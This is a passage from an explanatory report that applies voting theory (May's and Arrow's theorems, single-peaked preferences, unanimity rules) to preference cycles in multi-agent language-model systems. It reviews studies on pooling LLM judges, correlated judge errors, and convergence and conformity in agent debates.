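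### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

A system that votes afresh on every pair of options has few alternatives to majority rule, even if majority rule seems to cause the cycles. In 1952 Kenneth May proposed four conditions for rules that turn votes between two options into a win for one of them or a tie. *Universal domain* requires a result for every possible combination of votes. *Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same if voters exchange ballots. *Neutrality* requires the result to reverse if every voter switches sides. *Positive responsiveness* requires an option that is winning or tied to win if some voters switch to it and nobody else changes. *May's theorem* is that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions.

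In the *Borda count*, each voter ranks the options and gives one point to the last, two to the next to last, and so on. The option with the most points wins. When there are only two options, each voter gives two points to one and one point to the other, so the Borda count is the same as majority rule. Applied to each pair, it would therefore produce the same cycle for the three models in the table. Plurality voting and instant run-offs also reduce to majority rule on a pair.

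May's theorem need not apply to Kaesberg's agents, because they distribute up to 25 points and so their ballots can show how strongly they favour an option. But an agent that always puts all its points on its favourite casts an ordinary vote.

Developers could also drop anonymity and give some agents more weight. Kenneth Arrow's theorem covers this case and many others. It concerns procedures that turn the rankings of a fixed, finite group of voters into group preferences. Voters' rankings are complete and transitive, and may contain ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

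- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the group's preferences are always complete and transitive, perhaps with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how the voters rank x against y. If no voter's preference between them changes, neither does the group's.
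- *Non-dictatorship*: no voter is such that the group strictly prefers x to y whenever that voter does, for all options and all combinations of rankings.

*Arrow's theorem* is that no procedure satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on pairs satisfies every condition except social ordering.

A system that compares each pair of plans in a new session satisfies independence almost automatically, since its agents see only two plans at a time. If it also follows unanimous preferences and always picks one of the two plans, then either one agent's preferences always prevail, or some combination of consistent rankings makes the system produce a cycle. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) reviews proofs of the theorem in this form, as a generalisation of Condorcet's example.

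Arrow's theorem guarantees only that such a combination exists, so a weighted vote might produce cycles too rarely for anyone to notice. But a developer who wants to rule out cycles has to give up one of the conditions.

### Ranking the plans once

A software system can easily give up independence. The hospital can ask its models to rank all three plans together, add up the Borda points, store the totals, and answer every later question about two plans by comparing their totals. These answers can't form a cycle, because the totals are a utility function. The three models in the table give each plan 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, so all three plans tie. A fixed tie-breaking order can rank them, but that ranking comes from the developer rather than the models.

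The drawback is that the group's choice between two plans can depend on how the voters rank other plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 voters and four options. Six voters rank them x, z, w, y, eight rank them z, x, y, w, and the last ranks them y, x, z, w. Option z beats x by 52 points to 51. If the last voter changes its ranking to x, y, w, z, then x beats z by 52 points to 51. In both cases, seven voters prefer x to z and eight prefer z to x. The group's choice reverses although no voter's preference between the two has changed, and the second result goes against the majority. For the hospital, the choice between build and buy could depend on where voters rank a weak fourth plan.

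Models can also give each plan a score, which carries more information than a ranking. If the system stores and adds the scores, the group's choices are again transitive, and the score for one plan need not depend on which others are available. If the models instead score the plans again for every comparison, random variation between replies can reintroduce cycles.

Adding scores can also give one model more influence than the others. Arrow objected that it seems to make no sense to add one person's utility to another's, because there is no common unit. Language models can likewise score plans on the same scale but use it differently. Suppose each of the three models gives its first, second and third choices 7, 6 and 5 points, so that every plan gets 18 points. If Model 1 instead gives build 9, buy 5 and patch 1, the totals are 20 for build, 17 for buy and 14 for patch. The group now has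 Model 1's ranking, perhaps only because that model uses more of the scale. A developer can rescale every model's scores to the same range, but this would erase any real differences in strength of preference.

### Voters who agree on a line

Another way out is to give up unrestricted domain, which works if the voters' rankings follow a certain pattern. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged on a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences can't produce a majority cycle. If the voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

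The hospital's plans could lie on a line from least to most change: patch, buy, build. A cautious model would rank them in that order, and an ambitious one in reverse. A third model might rank them buy, build, patch. Buy beats both other plans by two votes to one, and build beats patch, so the group's ranking matches the third model's.

Condorcet's three rankings don't fit any such line (Morreau 2014, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). With three options, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But in the table each plan is one model's last choice, so whichever plan goes in the middle, one model's preferences aren't single-peaked.

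A weaker condition, which Amartya Sen published in 1966, also makes majority preferences transitive when the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally. In every set of three options, there must be one that no voter puts first, one that no voter puts second, or one that no voter puts third. If all the voters agree, for example, that buying isn't the worst plan, they don't need to have a common line in mind.

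Black's result can fail with an even number of voters, because majority votes can tie. Suppose one model ranks three plans in the order patch, build, buy, and another ranks them buy, patch, build. These rankings are single-peaked on the line buy, patch, build. Build ties with buy, and buy ties with patch, but both models prefer patch to build. If a program breaks the ties by choosing build over buy and buy over patch, it creates a cycle.

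Hervé Moulin's remedy is to add a *phantom voter*, a fixed ballot that is single-peaked on the same line and makes the total number of ballots odd. This is simple to program, but with two real voters the phantom's ballot decides every disagreement, so the developer who wrote it has a lot of influence.

Single-peakedness is a property of the voters' preferences, so a developer can't produce it by choosing a voting rule, although some theorists argue that discussion before a vote can encourage it. It is plausible when voters rank the options mainly by one quantity, such as cost. It is less plausible for the hospital's plans if one model ranks them mainly by cost, another by reliability and the third by control over data.

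### Waiting for everyone to agree

A group can also require unanimity and choose x over y only if every voter prefers x. If all voters prefer build to buy and buy to patch, they all prefer build to patch, so these choices are transitive, but they are often incomplete. The three models in the table don't agree on any pair, so their group has no preferences.

Treating every unresolved pair as a tie makes the preferences complete, but the ties are not transitive. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that this problem is general. If a procedure satisfies Arrow's other conditions but only its strict preferences have to be transitive, there is always an *oligarchy* of one or more voters (a dictator if there is only one). Its members prevail whenever they all agree, and each can veto any strict preference that goes against their own.

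Because the hospital needs an answer, the rule for unresolved pairs matters as much as unanimity. Suppose the only voters are Model 1 and Model 3, which agree on build over buy but disagree about the other two pairs. If a separate coin flip decides each of those pairs, there is a one-in-four chance that the group chooses buy over patch and patch over build, which completes the cycle of build over buy, buy over patch and patch over build.

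If the program instead takes the first agent's answer, as Kaesberg's program does when repeated votes produce no winner, there is no cycle as long as that agent is consistent. But requiring unanimity with this fallback makes the first agent a dictator, even though every agent votes. The group's choice matches that agent's on every pair, because a unanimous vote includes its vote and any other result defaults to its answer.

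A third possibility is for the group to keep what it has unless every member prefers the alternative. John Wentworth once proposed a committee with this rule as a model of systems, such as financial markets, that nobody can exploit but that have no utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example in which two people, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy, and David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but would keep anchovy if offered either of the others.

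These swaps can't go in a circle, because each one makes both people better off. Yet no utility function describes the pair's preferences. If refusing to swap meant that two pizzas had equal utility, anchovy would equal both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The pizza the pair ends up with also depends on the one it starts with.

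Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee like this wastes opportunities, though Wentworth had earlier argued that there is nothing wrong with it. John could agree not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy if David agreed not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. If they made both swaps, they would move from mushroom to pepperoni and each gain one unit of utility. The agreement also completes their joint preferences, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom.

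If offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni are much more common than the other kind, this agreement may leave David worse off. If so, they can draw lots beforehand to decide which promises take effect, using probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. On average they then get more pepperoni and less mushroom, which both prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch rather than a full proof. It assumes that the two people have similar expectations about future offers, and that they plan ahead when they make the agreement but ignore the future when they swap. The second assumption is less strange for software, since a developer can do the planning and write the agreement into the group's decision rule. Without such an agreement, a committee that requires unanimity avoids cycles partly by passing up changes that would benefit all its members.

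### Noise within agents, disagreement between them

When a group pools many independent replies, the majority on each pair of options will almost certainly favor the one that the agents choose with higher average probability. Voting therefore removes cycles if these averages fit a single ranking, and produces a cycle in almost every vote if they don't. When agents share a ranking but reply noisily, the averages still fit that ranking as long as each agent follows it more than half the time. When agents disagree about the ranking, the average preference on one pair can reverse and create a cycle.

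In a small group, disagreement can make the majority's preferences cycle more often than each member's, even without Condorcet's pattern. Suppose two models rank three plans in the order build, buy, patch, the third ranks them patch, build, buy, and each answers against its own ranking 20% of the time. Without these errors, the first two models would win every pairwise vote and there would be no cycle. But the third model disagrees with them on two of the three pairs, which makes those votes close and more easily changed by errors. With one reply per model on each pair, the majority's cycle rate is 21%, compared with 16% for each model.

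A vote among copies of the same model can also produce a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B's more frequent answers about the athlete, the executive and the old woman form a cycle, so a large vote among independent copies would return that cycle almost every time. The table compares two imaginary models. One has a single ranking and answers against it 20% of the time. The other picks one of Condorcet's three rankings at random before each reply and follows it exactly.

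| Copies voting | Cycle rate with one noisy ranking | Cycle rate with three conflicting rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 33% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 42% |
| 9 | 1.9% | 63% |

Both models look inconsistent when the hospital asks them once about each pair. Adding more copies to the vote removes nearly all of the first model's inconsistency but makes the second model's worse, so a single model's cycle rate is not enough to predict whether voting among its copies will remove cycles or create them.

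## What happens in practice when the votes of several models are pooled?

Researchers often pool pairwise choices from several language models, usually to grade other models' answers or to rank search results. They have mostly tested whether pooling improves accuracy. None of the main experiments reports triad cycle rates for both the pooled votes and the individual judges. Such figures may exist, since *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of intransitivity "under various aggregation schemes". The experiments do show how much judges' errors overlap, and this overlap limits how much voting can reduce cycles.

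### Deleting the cycles

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to turn the votes of several judges into a ranking without cycles. Each judge's choices form a *preference graph*, with a point for every answer and an arrow from the preferred answer in each pair to the other. A program combines the graphs, weighting each arrow by the number of votes for it. It then looks for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle, and deletes them. It ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

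Suppose nine judges compare the hospital's plans. Build beats buy by 7 votes to 2, buy beats patch by 6 to 3, and patch beats build by 5 to 4, which makes a cycle. The ranking build, buy, patch requires the program to delete 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 votes. Every other ranking requires at least 12, so the program returns this one. The system then chooses build over patch, although five of the nine judges prefer patch.

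With three plans, a program can check all six rankings. Ten answers have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, and no known algorithm finds the lightest set quickly for every large graph. Hu and colleagues therefore used an approximation, which removes every cycle but may delete more votes than necessary.

In a test of the method, Qwen2 72B wrote ten answers to each question from five benchmarks, including ones on programming and mathematics. Three much smaller models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B) compared the answers in pairs, and the program selected the top-ranked answer.

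| How the program selected an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 51.29 |
| One small judge, no deletion | 52.04 to 52.73 |
| One small judge, with deletion | 53.33 to 53.61 |
| Majority voting by three small judges | 53.73 |
| Three graphs added, no deletion | 54.87 |
| Three graphs added, with deletion | 56.05 |

These scores measure the quality of the selected answers, not the consistency of the votes. The program deleted any cycles from the final ranking, so their absence is not evidence that pooling alone removes them. Hu and colleagues counted cycles only for single judges, such as GPT-4o.

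The scores suggest that cycles survived the pooling. Deletion does nothing to a graph without cycles, yet it raised the pooled score by 1.2 points, about as much as it raised the small judges' individual scores. Some of these cycles may have been trivial, though. When judges disagree about a pair, the combined graph can contain arrows in both directions between the two answers, and the program deletes the lighter arrow.

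Hu and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that most cycles are noise. That is plausible when one answer is right, but less so when judges have different priorities. For example, the nine votes on the hospital's plans could come from four judges who rank them build, buy, patch; two who rank them buy, patch, build; and three who rank them patch, build, buy. None of these judges has made a mistake, but deletion still overrules the five who prefer patch to build.

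The method also provably recovers the true ranking with high probability if there are enough judges and each judge reverses each arrow independently, with the same probability below one half. If that probability is 0.5 − ε, the chance of failure with N judges and ten ranked answers is at most 90 × exp(−Nε²/2). For judges who are wrong 20% of the time, this formula guarantees nothing with fewer than 100 judges and guarantees a 95% chance of success only with at least 167. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula is a worst-case bound. The guarantee doesn't apply if the judges share their errors.

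Deletion also has little effect when cycles are rare. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tried it on four single judges with cycle rates between 0.8% and 4.1%, and found almost nothing to improve. At least half the documents had no cycles for any judge, while the worst document had a cycle rate of 30.4%. Cycles were concentrated in documents where the options differed only subtly.

### Merging complete rankings

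Another approach is to have each model rank all the options and then merge the rankings. *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on search results, with 100 passages for each of 43 queries. Nine models first compared every pair of passages in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the answer changed with the order.

They then counted the sets of three passages that didn't fit any ranking. These included full cycles and some sets with ties, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and C preferred to A. GPT-4 averaged 4,528 inconsistent sets per query, 2.8% of the 161,700 possible, but only 79 were full cycles. Gemma 7B had the fewest full cycles, less than one per query, but the most inconsistent sets, 13,483. It strongly favoured one position, so many of its comparisons became ties, which can't be part of a full cycle. A low count of full cycles can therefore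 mean that a model has few stable preferences.

For the pooled rankings, Zeng and colleagues used standard sorting algorithms, which don't compare every pair because they assume that preferences are transitive. They then merged the lists with a Borda count. A ranked list can't contain a cycle, so there were no cycles to count before or after the merger. But cycles in the underlying comparisons can make a list depend on the passages' starting order.

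Zeng and colleagues measured this dependence by sorting the same passages from 100 different starting orders. The table shows the average share of passage pairs that appear in opposite orders in two of the resulting lists. Each pool contains three models, grouped by size.

| Pool | Heapsort: average member | Heapsort: pool | Bubblesort: average member | Bubblesort: pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 7.0% | 6.2% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
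| Medium models | 8.6% | 7.6% | 20.5% | 22.6% |
| Large models | 9.5% | 8.4% | 18.3% | 19.7% |

Pooling made the rankings slightly more stable than the average member's with one sorting algorithm, Heapsort, and slightly less stable with the other, Bubblesort. No pool was more stable than its most stable member. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring consistency before and after pooling, and it shows no clear benefit.

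### Weighting judges by reliability

An ordinary vote gives an erratic judge as much influence as a careful one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extended the Bradley–Terry model to correct this. Each option i has a score sᵢ that is the same for every judge, and each judge k has a number σₖ that measures how erratic it is. The probability that judge k chooses i over j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

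If build scores one point more than buy, a judge with σ = 0.5 chooses build 88% of the time, while a judge with σ = 2 chooses it 62% of the time. A program estimates the scores and each judge's σ from the judges' comparisons, without human answers to check them against. The final ranking is necessarily transitive because every option has a single score.

Qian and colleagues used eight small open models as judges to compare summaries of news articles and replies in conversations. A judge's estimated reliability closely followed its consistency, with a rank correlation (where 1 means the same order) of 0.95 for summaries and 0.90 for conversations. The correlation between estimated reliability and agreement with people was lower, at 0.86 and 0.60. The method therefore rewards consistency more than accuracy, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent majority with a shared bias could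 keep its influence.

Weighting improved the jury's correlation with human rankings only slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505 for summaries and from 0.585 to 0.599 for conversations. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 for summaries. For conversations, it reached 0.637 when the program used only the direction of each preference, a higher correlation than any version of the full jury achieved.

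Qian and colleagues measured cycles for single judges but not for the jury. They write that inconsistencies tend to average out, but they infer this from the quality of the jury's rankings. Their cycle counts also need some care. When judges compared how engaging conversational replies were, their average cycle rate was 44%. Each conversation had six replies, and by a formula from Pokharel and colleagues, at most 8 of the 20 triads among six options (40%) can be cycles. The reported rate exceeds this maximum, probably because the count includes pairs on which a judge's preference changed with the order of the replies.

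### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

Voting cancels noise only to the extent that judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models differ. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer.

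Kohli recorded a 1 whenever a judge was wrong and a 0 whenever it was right, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' records. The correlation is 0 if two judges make errors independently and 1 if they make errors on exactly the same cases. The average across pairs was 0.391.

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the real votes. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The average of k votes with correlation φ between each pair has variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ). Setting the two equal gives

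n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges this similar would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs. It would have been right on about 94% if the judges had made errors independently. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, but Kohli could identify it only by using the correct answers. The panel did better than a judge picked at random would be expected to do, because the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time.

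Choosing models from different developers didn't help much. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. The result also held on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two replies. The nine judges were worth 1.99 independent votes, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge. The models are no longer current, and Kohli notes that future ones may overlap less.

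Copies of one model share even more of their errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several replies from the same model and counted each as a vote on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons. Errors correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. By Kohli's formula, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model at most 1.37. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

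Kohli and Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and correlation, not preference cycles. But a correlation near 1 means that a model gives almost the same answer every time, so a vote among its copies can do little to remove any cycles in its preferences.

High correlation between errors is only one sign that a panel adds little. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot replies that contained advertisements. Pairs of judges typically agreed on only about 70% of the comparisons, but the panel's majority vote still predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

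### What shared errors do to cycles

When nine judges share one ranking and each answers against it 20% of the time, voting lowers the cycle rate from 16% to 1.9% if their errors are independent. If their errors have the correlation that Kohli found, the majority's cycle rate depends on why the errors are correlated.

The judges might all give the same answer on a random 39.1% of pairs and answer independently on the rest. The majority would then go against the ranking on 9.0% of pairs and have a cycle rate of 8.2%. Alternatively, some pairs might be harder than others for every judge. Yang and colleagues used a model of this kind, with beta-distributed error rates, and it predicted their juries' accuracy to within two percentage points. With Kohli's correlation, the majority's error rate under this model is 15.8% and its cycle rate is 13.3%, so nine judges would be only slightly more consistent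 than one.

Both calculations assume that errors on different pairs are independent, but a bias can link them. Suppose all the judges favour longer proposals, and the vendor has sent 90 pages, the hospital's own developers 40, and the team that maintains the old system two. The judges will choose buy over build, build over patch, and buy over patch. Like choosing by alphabetical order, this bias can't create a cycle, but it could make the panel less accurate. Pokharel and colleagues point out that counting cycles can't detect a judge with a consistent bias.

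Voting can strengthen a shared bias. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges on claims for which the evidence conflicted. The judges could decline to take a side, but a single judge took a side in 84.0% of cases, and a majority vote of three took a side in 88.7%. On a second set of claims, voting made no measurable difference. The jury theorem predicts an increase when each judge is wrong more than half the time, although correlated errors make it smaller.

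A bias towards a position is different because it can create cycles. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the reply labelled A on RewardBench. Suppose the hospital labels build as A when comparing it with buy, buy as A when comparing it with patch, and patch as A when comparing it with build. If the judges can't tell the plans apart and always answer A, they unanimously return the cycle the hospital started with. Adding more judges with the same bias won't help, but asking each question in both orders will reveal the bias.

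Similarity between judges also helps, because majority cycles require disagreement. If each of three judges has a 50% chance of adopting one common ranking and otherwise picks one at random, majority cycles occur 2.8% of the time, half the rate for entirely random rankings. With an 80% chance, the rate falls to 0.6%.

Replacing similar judges with more varied ones may therefore reduce the cycles caused by noise, because varied judges cancel more of one another's errors, but it may also add cycles because the judges rank the plans differently. Kohli's correlations don't show which effect is larger, because they come from separate questions with right answers, not from sets of three options that the judges compared in every pairing.

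## Does debate make a group's choices more consistent?

Debate changes the agents' answers before the system combines them. If every agent ends up with the same answer, the final vote doesn't change it. Whether debate removes preference cycles therefore depends on what the agents converge to and whether they converge in the same way for every pair of options.

### Three ways to converge

Suppose the hospital's system holds a separate debate about each pair of plans, and one agent persuades the others every time. The group then makes that agent's choices, so it is exactly as transitive as that agent. This can lose the consistency gained by voting. In the earlier example of nine agents with one noisy ranking, independent votes cut the cycle rate from 16% to 1.9%. If eight of them follow the ninth instead, the rate stays at 16%, even though every decision is unanimous.

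Agents may instead move to whichever side had more support at the start. With Condorcet's three rankings, which split the models two to one on every pair, this makes a cycle very likely. For comparison, imagine that a randomly chosen member decides each pair. The majority's side wins each pair with probability 2/3, so the probability of a cycle is

(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3

where the first term is the majority's cycle and the second is the same cycle in reverse. If debate raises the majority side's chance of winning each pair to 95%, the probability becomes 0.95³ + 0.05³, or 86%. A plain vote would produce the cycle every time, so debate is no worse than voting here. It is much worse than letting a random member decide, and the unanimous result hides the split that caused the cycle.

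Debate between two agents can produce cyclic choices even when each agent's preferences are transitive. Suppose the agents rank the options in opposite orders, a program randomly picks who speaks first in each debate, and the first speaker always wins. The choice between any two options is then a coin flip, so 25% of triads form a cycle. If the same agent spoke first in every debate, there would be no cycles.

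### How far do debates converge?

Debates between language models tend to move towards agreement. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran three-round discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit that had divided human readers, and 1,044 yes-or-no questions based on news articles. They gave each agent some of the relevant facts and a starting position of yes or no. Most groups were copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5). The agents' positions grew more alike as the discussion went on.

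The groups also retained fewer of the facts that mattered most to the question. By the last round, retention had fallen by 22% to 72%, depending on the model, the type of question and who could read whose messages. Interaction caused much of this loss. On the news questions, copies of GPT-4.1 lost 68% of these facts when they could all read one another's messages, but only 19% over three rounds without contact.

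In 59% to 76% of cases, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion pulls a group back towards the model's own view, whatever positions its agents started from. The lower figure is weak evidence, because coin flips would match on half of yes-or-no questions.

If debate brings agents back to one model's ranking, and that ranking is consistent, cycles should become rarer. But if facts are lost during debate, cycles could become more common. Agents might keep the facts about cost when they debate build and buy, but keep the facts about reliability when they debate buy and patch. The group would then judge each pair by a different standard, as in the example of the three cars. Wan and colleagues studied separate questions, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

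Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from the physics of magnets to explain when a group locks into agreement. For a choice between A and B, let m be the share of agents that choose A minus the share that choose B. An even split gives m = 0, and unanimity for A gives m = 1. In the next round, on average,

m(next) = tanh((λzm + h) / T)

Here λ is how strongly an agent tends to conform, z is roughly the number of other agents whose answers it sees, and h is its own lean towards A. T is the *temperature*, which controls how random a language model's output is. The S-shaped function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

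The effect of debate depends critically on λz/T, with a threshold around 1. Suppose h/T is 0.05, so that agents answering alone choose A 52.5% of the time. If λz/T is 0.5, debate raises that share only to about 55%. If λz/T is 2, the share rises to 57% in the second round, 67% in the third, 81% in the fourth and 93% in the fifth, and levels off at 98%. In the small groups that developers use, chance makes this threshold less sharp.

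Okawa tested the idea on groups that built share portfolios and groups that compared chatbots' replies. At temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled within a round or two on a biased answer, such as a portfolio heavy in American shares. At higher temperatures, they were less likely to amplify their initial lean. But low temperature also makes agents agree without debate, because h/T grows as T falls. Okawa's estimates of λ for the GPT models were below zero, so conformity may explain little of their agreement.

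Locking in can reduce cycles when the agents' leans fit one ranking. If an agent favours the higher-ranked plan 52.5% of the time on every pair, its answers form a cycle 24.9% of the time. If debate raises that share to 98.1%, the cycle rate falls to 1.9%. These figures describe the average course of a large group. In a small group, the first-round majority is almost random, and debate may lock in whichever side happens to be ahead. Nine agents that start at 52.5% and always adopt their initial majority would be unanimous on every pair but still produce a cycle 24.6% of the time. If the leans form a cycle, as GPT-OSS 20B's did for the athlete, the executive and the old woman, strengthening them makes the cycle more likely.

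Agents also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the other agents. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed and had every copy answer again under three separate conditions: reconsidering its answer alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

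| What the agent saw | Agents that changed their answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the others | 37.0% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone but switches to another agent's answer when it sees what the others chose. Of the agents that kept their answer alone, 29.3% conformed. Only 39% of all changes made after seeing the others' answers met the definition, so counting them all as conformity would greatly overstate it. The rates also depend on the model and the questions. The share of agents that changed their answer alone ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. All these figures come from questions that had already divided the group.

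The difference between reconsidering alone and conforming matters for cycles. An agent that reconsiders alone may be drawing another noisy answer, and a later vote can average out that noise. Conformity makes the agents' answers correlated, so a vote averages out less of the noise. It may also favour the side with more supporters. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 14% of the time when one peer was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. If agents also favour the more popular answer when they compare plans, a group with Condorcet's rankings would move towards the cycle.

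### Mixing different models

Using different models can make agreement among agents less automatic. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested this on two policy questions with three options each. Three agents each argued for one option. Seven others, each told to prioritise a value such as security or simplicity, read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings.

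Sela measured how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were, from 0% for an even split to 100% for unanimity. On a question about child welfare, concentration averaged 70.9% when every agent ran on Mistral 7B and 46.1% when the seven evaluators ran on seven different small models. The leading option's first choices fell from about 5.6 of seven to about 4.5. On a question about housing, concentration fell from 46.0% to 22.9%, and the leading option's first choices fell from about 4.5 to 3.4.

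The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so they can't have copied one another. They had all read the same debate, and in the baseline they also shared one model's biases. Sela used only one model for the baseline, so copies of another model might have agreed more or less.

Mixing models can make cycles more likely. If four of seven evaluators share a first choice, that option beats both of the others, so the three options can't form a majority cycle. Sela's averages imply that in at least 21 of the 35 housing debates with mixed models, no option had four first choices, so a cycle was possible. The concentration figures don't show whether any occurred.

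The winner also varied more across repeats of the same question when the group mixed models. With one model, public housing won 23 of 25 debates. In 35 debates with mixed models, rent control won 15, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 were ties. The mixed group preserved disagreement, as Sela wanted, but its choice was harder to reproduce.

Agents can even converge on something that none of them wanted at first. In a design that Sela abandoned, evaluators read summaries of one another's criticisms and then reconsidered. They tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that no evaluator had originally endorsed. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a related effect, in which groups from some families of language models ended up outside the range of their members' opening opinions. This can't happen in the classical mathematical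 models of opinion, where people move towards an average of one another's views. The rankings that members hold before a debate therefore aren't always enough to predict how consistent the group will be afterwards.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Political theorists have proposed that discussion could prevent cycles without making everyone agree. It might bring people's rankings closer to being single-peaked, so that they fit one line of options and the middle voter's favourite wins. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with energy policy. People who discuss coal, natural gas and wind power may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, with coal the cheapest and dirtiest, wind the cleanest and most expensive, and gas in between. Someone who cares most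 about the environment might then rank wind first, gas second and coal last.

List calls agreement on such a line *meta-agreement*. In the hospital's case, the cycle would disappear if just one model changed part of its ranking, even if it kept the same favourite. The third of Condorcet's models ranks the plans patch, build, buy. If it came to see them as steps from least to most change, with buy in the middle, it would still put patch first but would prefer buy to build. Buy would then beat both other plans by two votes to one, and patch would beat build.

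List and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 13 issues from nine *Deliberative Polls*. In these polls, researchers interview a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend of moderated small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and interview them again afterwards. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the rankings of the most participants and recorded the share of participants it fitted. For Condorcet's three models, this share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options and no ties.

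The share rose by 10 percentage points on average, and by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas. It hardly changed on the three most prominent issues, which included Australia's referendum on becoming a republic. Participants who scored higher on factual questions after the weekend moved 15 points towards a common line, compared with 5 points for those who scored lower. Agreement about the best option fell slightly on average, so the participants weren't simply converging on one favourite.

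The evidence has limits. The standard errors are rough because the best-fitting line can change between the two interviews. Knowledgeable participants may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the discussion. List and colleagues mainly measured how well rankings fitted a line, and used simulations to show that a better fit makes a clear majority winner more likely. Some theorists also object that the conditions for meta-agreement are very demanding and leave little room for people who see an issue in fundamentally different terms.

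None of the debate experiments described here tests this hypothesis on language models, and it is unclear whether any others do. The human result may not carry over, because people in the polls learned more facts without agreeing more about the best option, while Wan and colleagues' agents lost facts as they converged. Losing facts could still produce a common line if cost were the only consideration left, but the hospital would have little reason to want that kind of consistency.

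The debates would also have to share a memory. Agents can't apply the reasoning they developed while comparing build and buy to the debate over buy and patch if that debate starts with no record of the first. Motger and colleagues found that most debate systems keep only a short-term memory, so the hospital would probably do better to discuss all three plans in one debate.

### Does debate beat voting on accuracy?

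Experiments that compare debate with voting usually measure accuracy. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) also proves a theorem about how an agent's belief in the correct answer changes during a debate. The paper applies the theorem only to accuracy, but the reasoning also has consequences for cycles.

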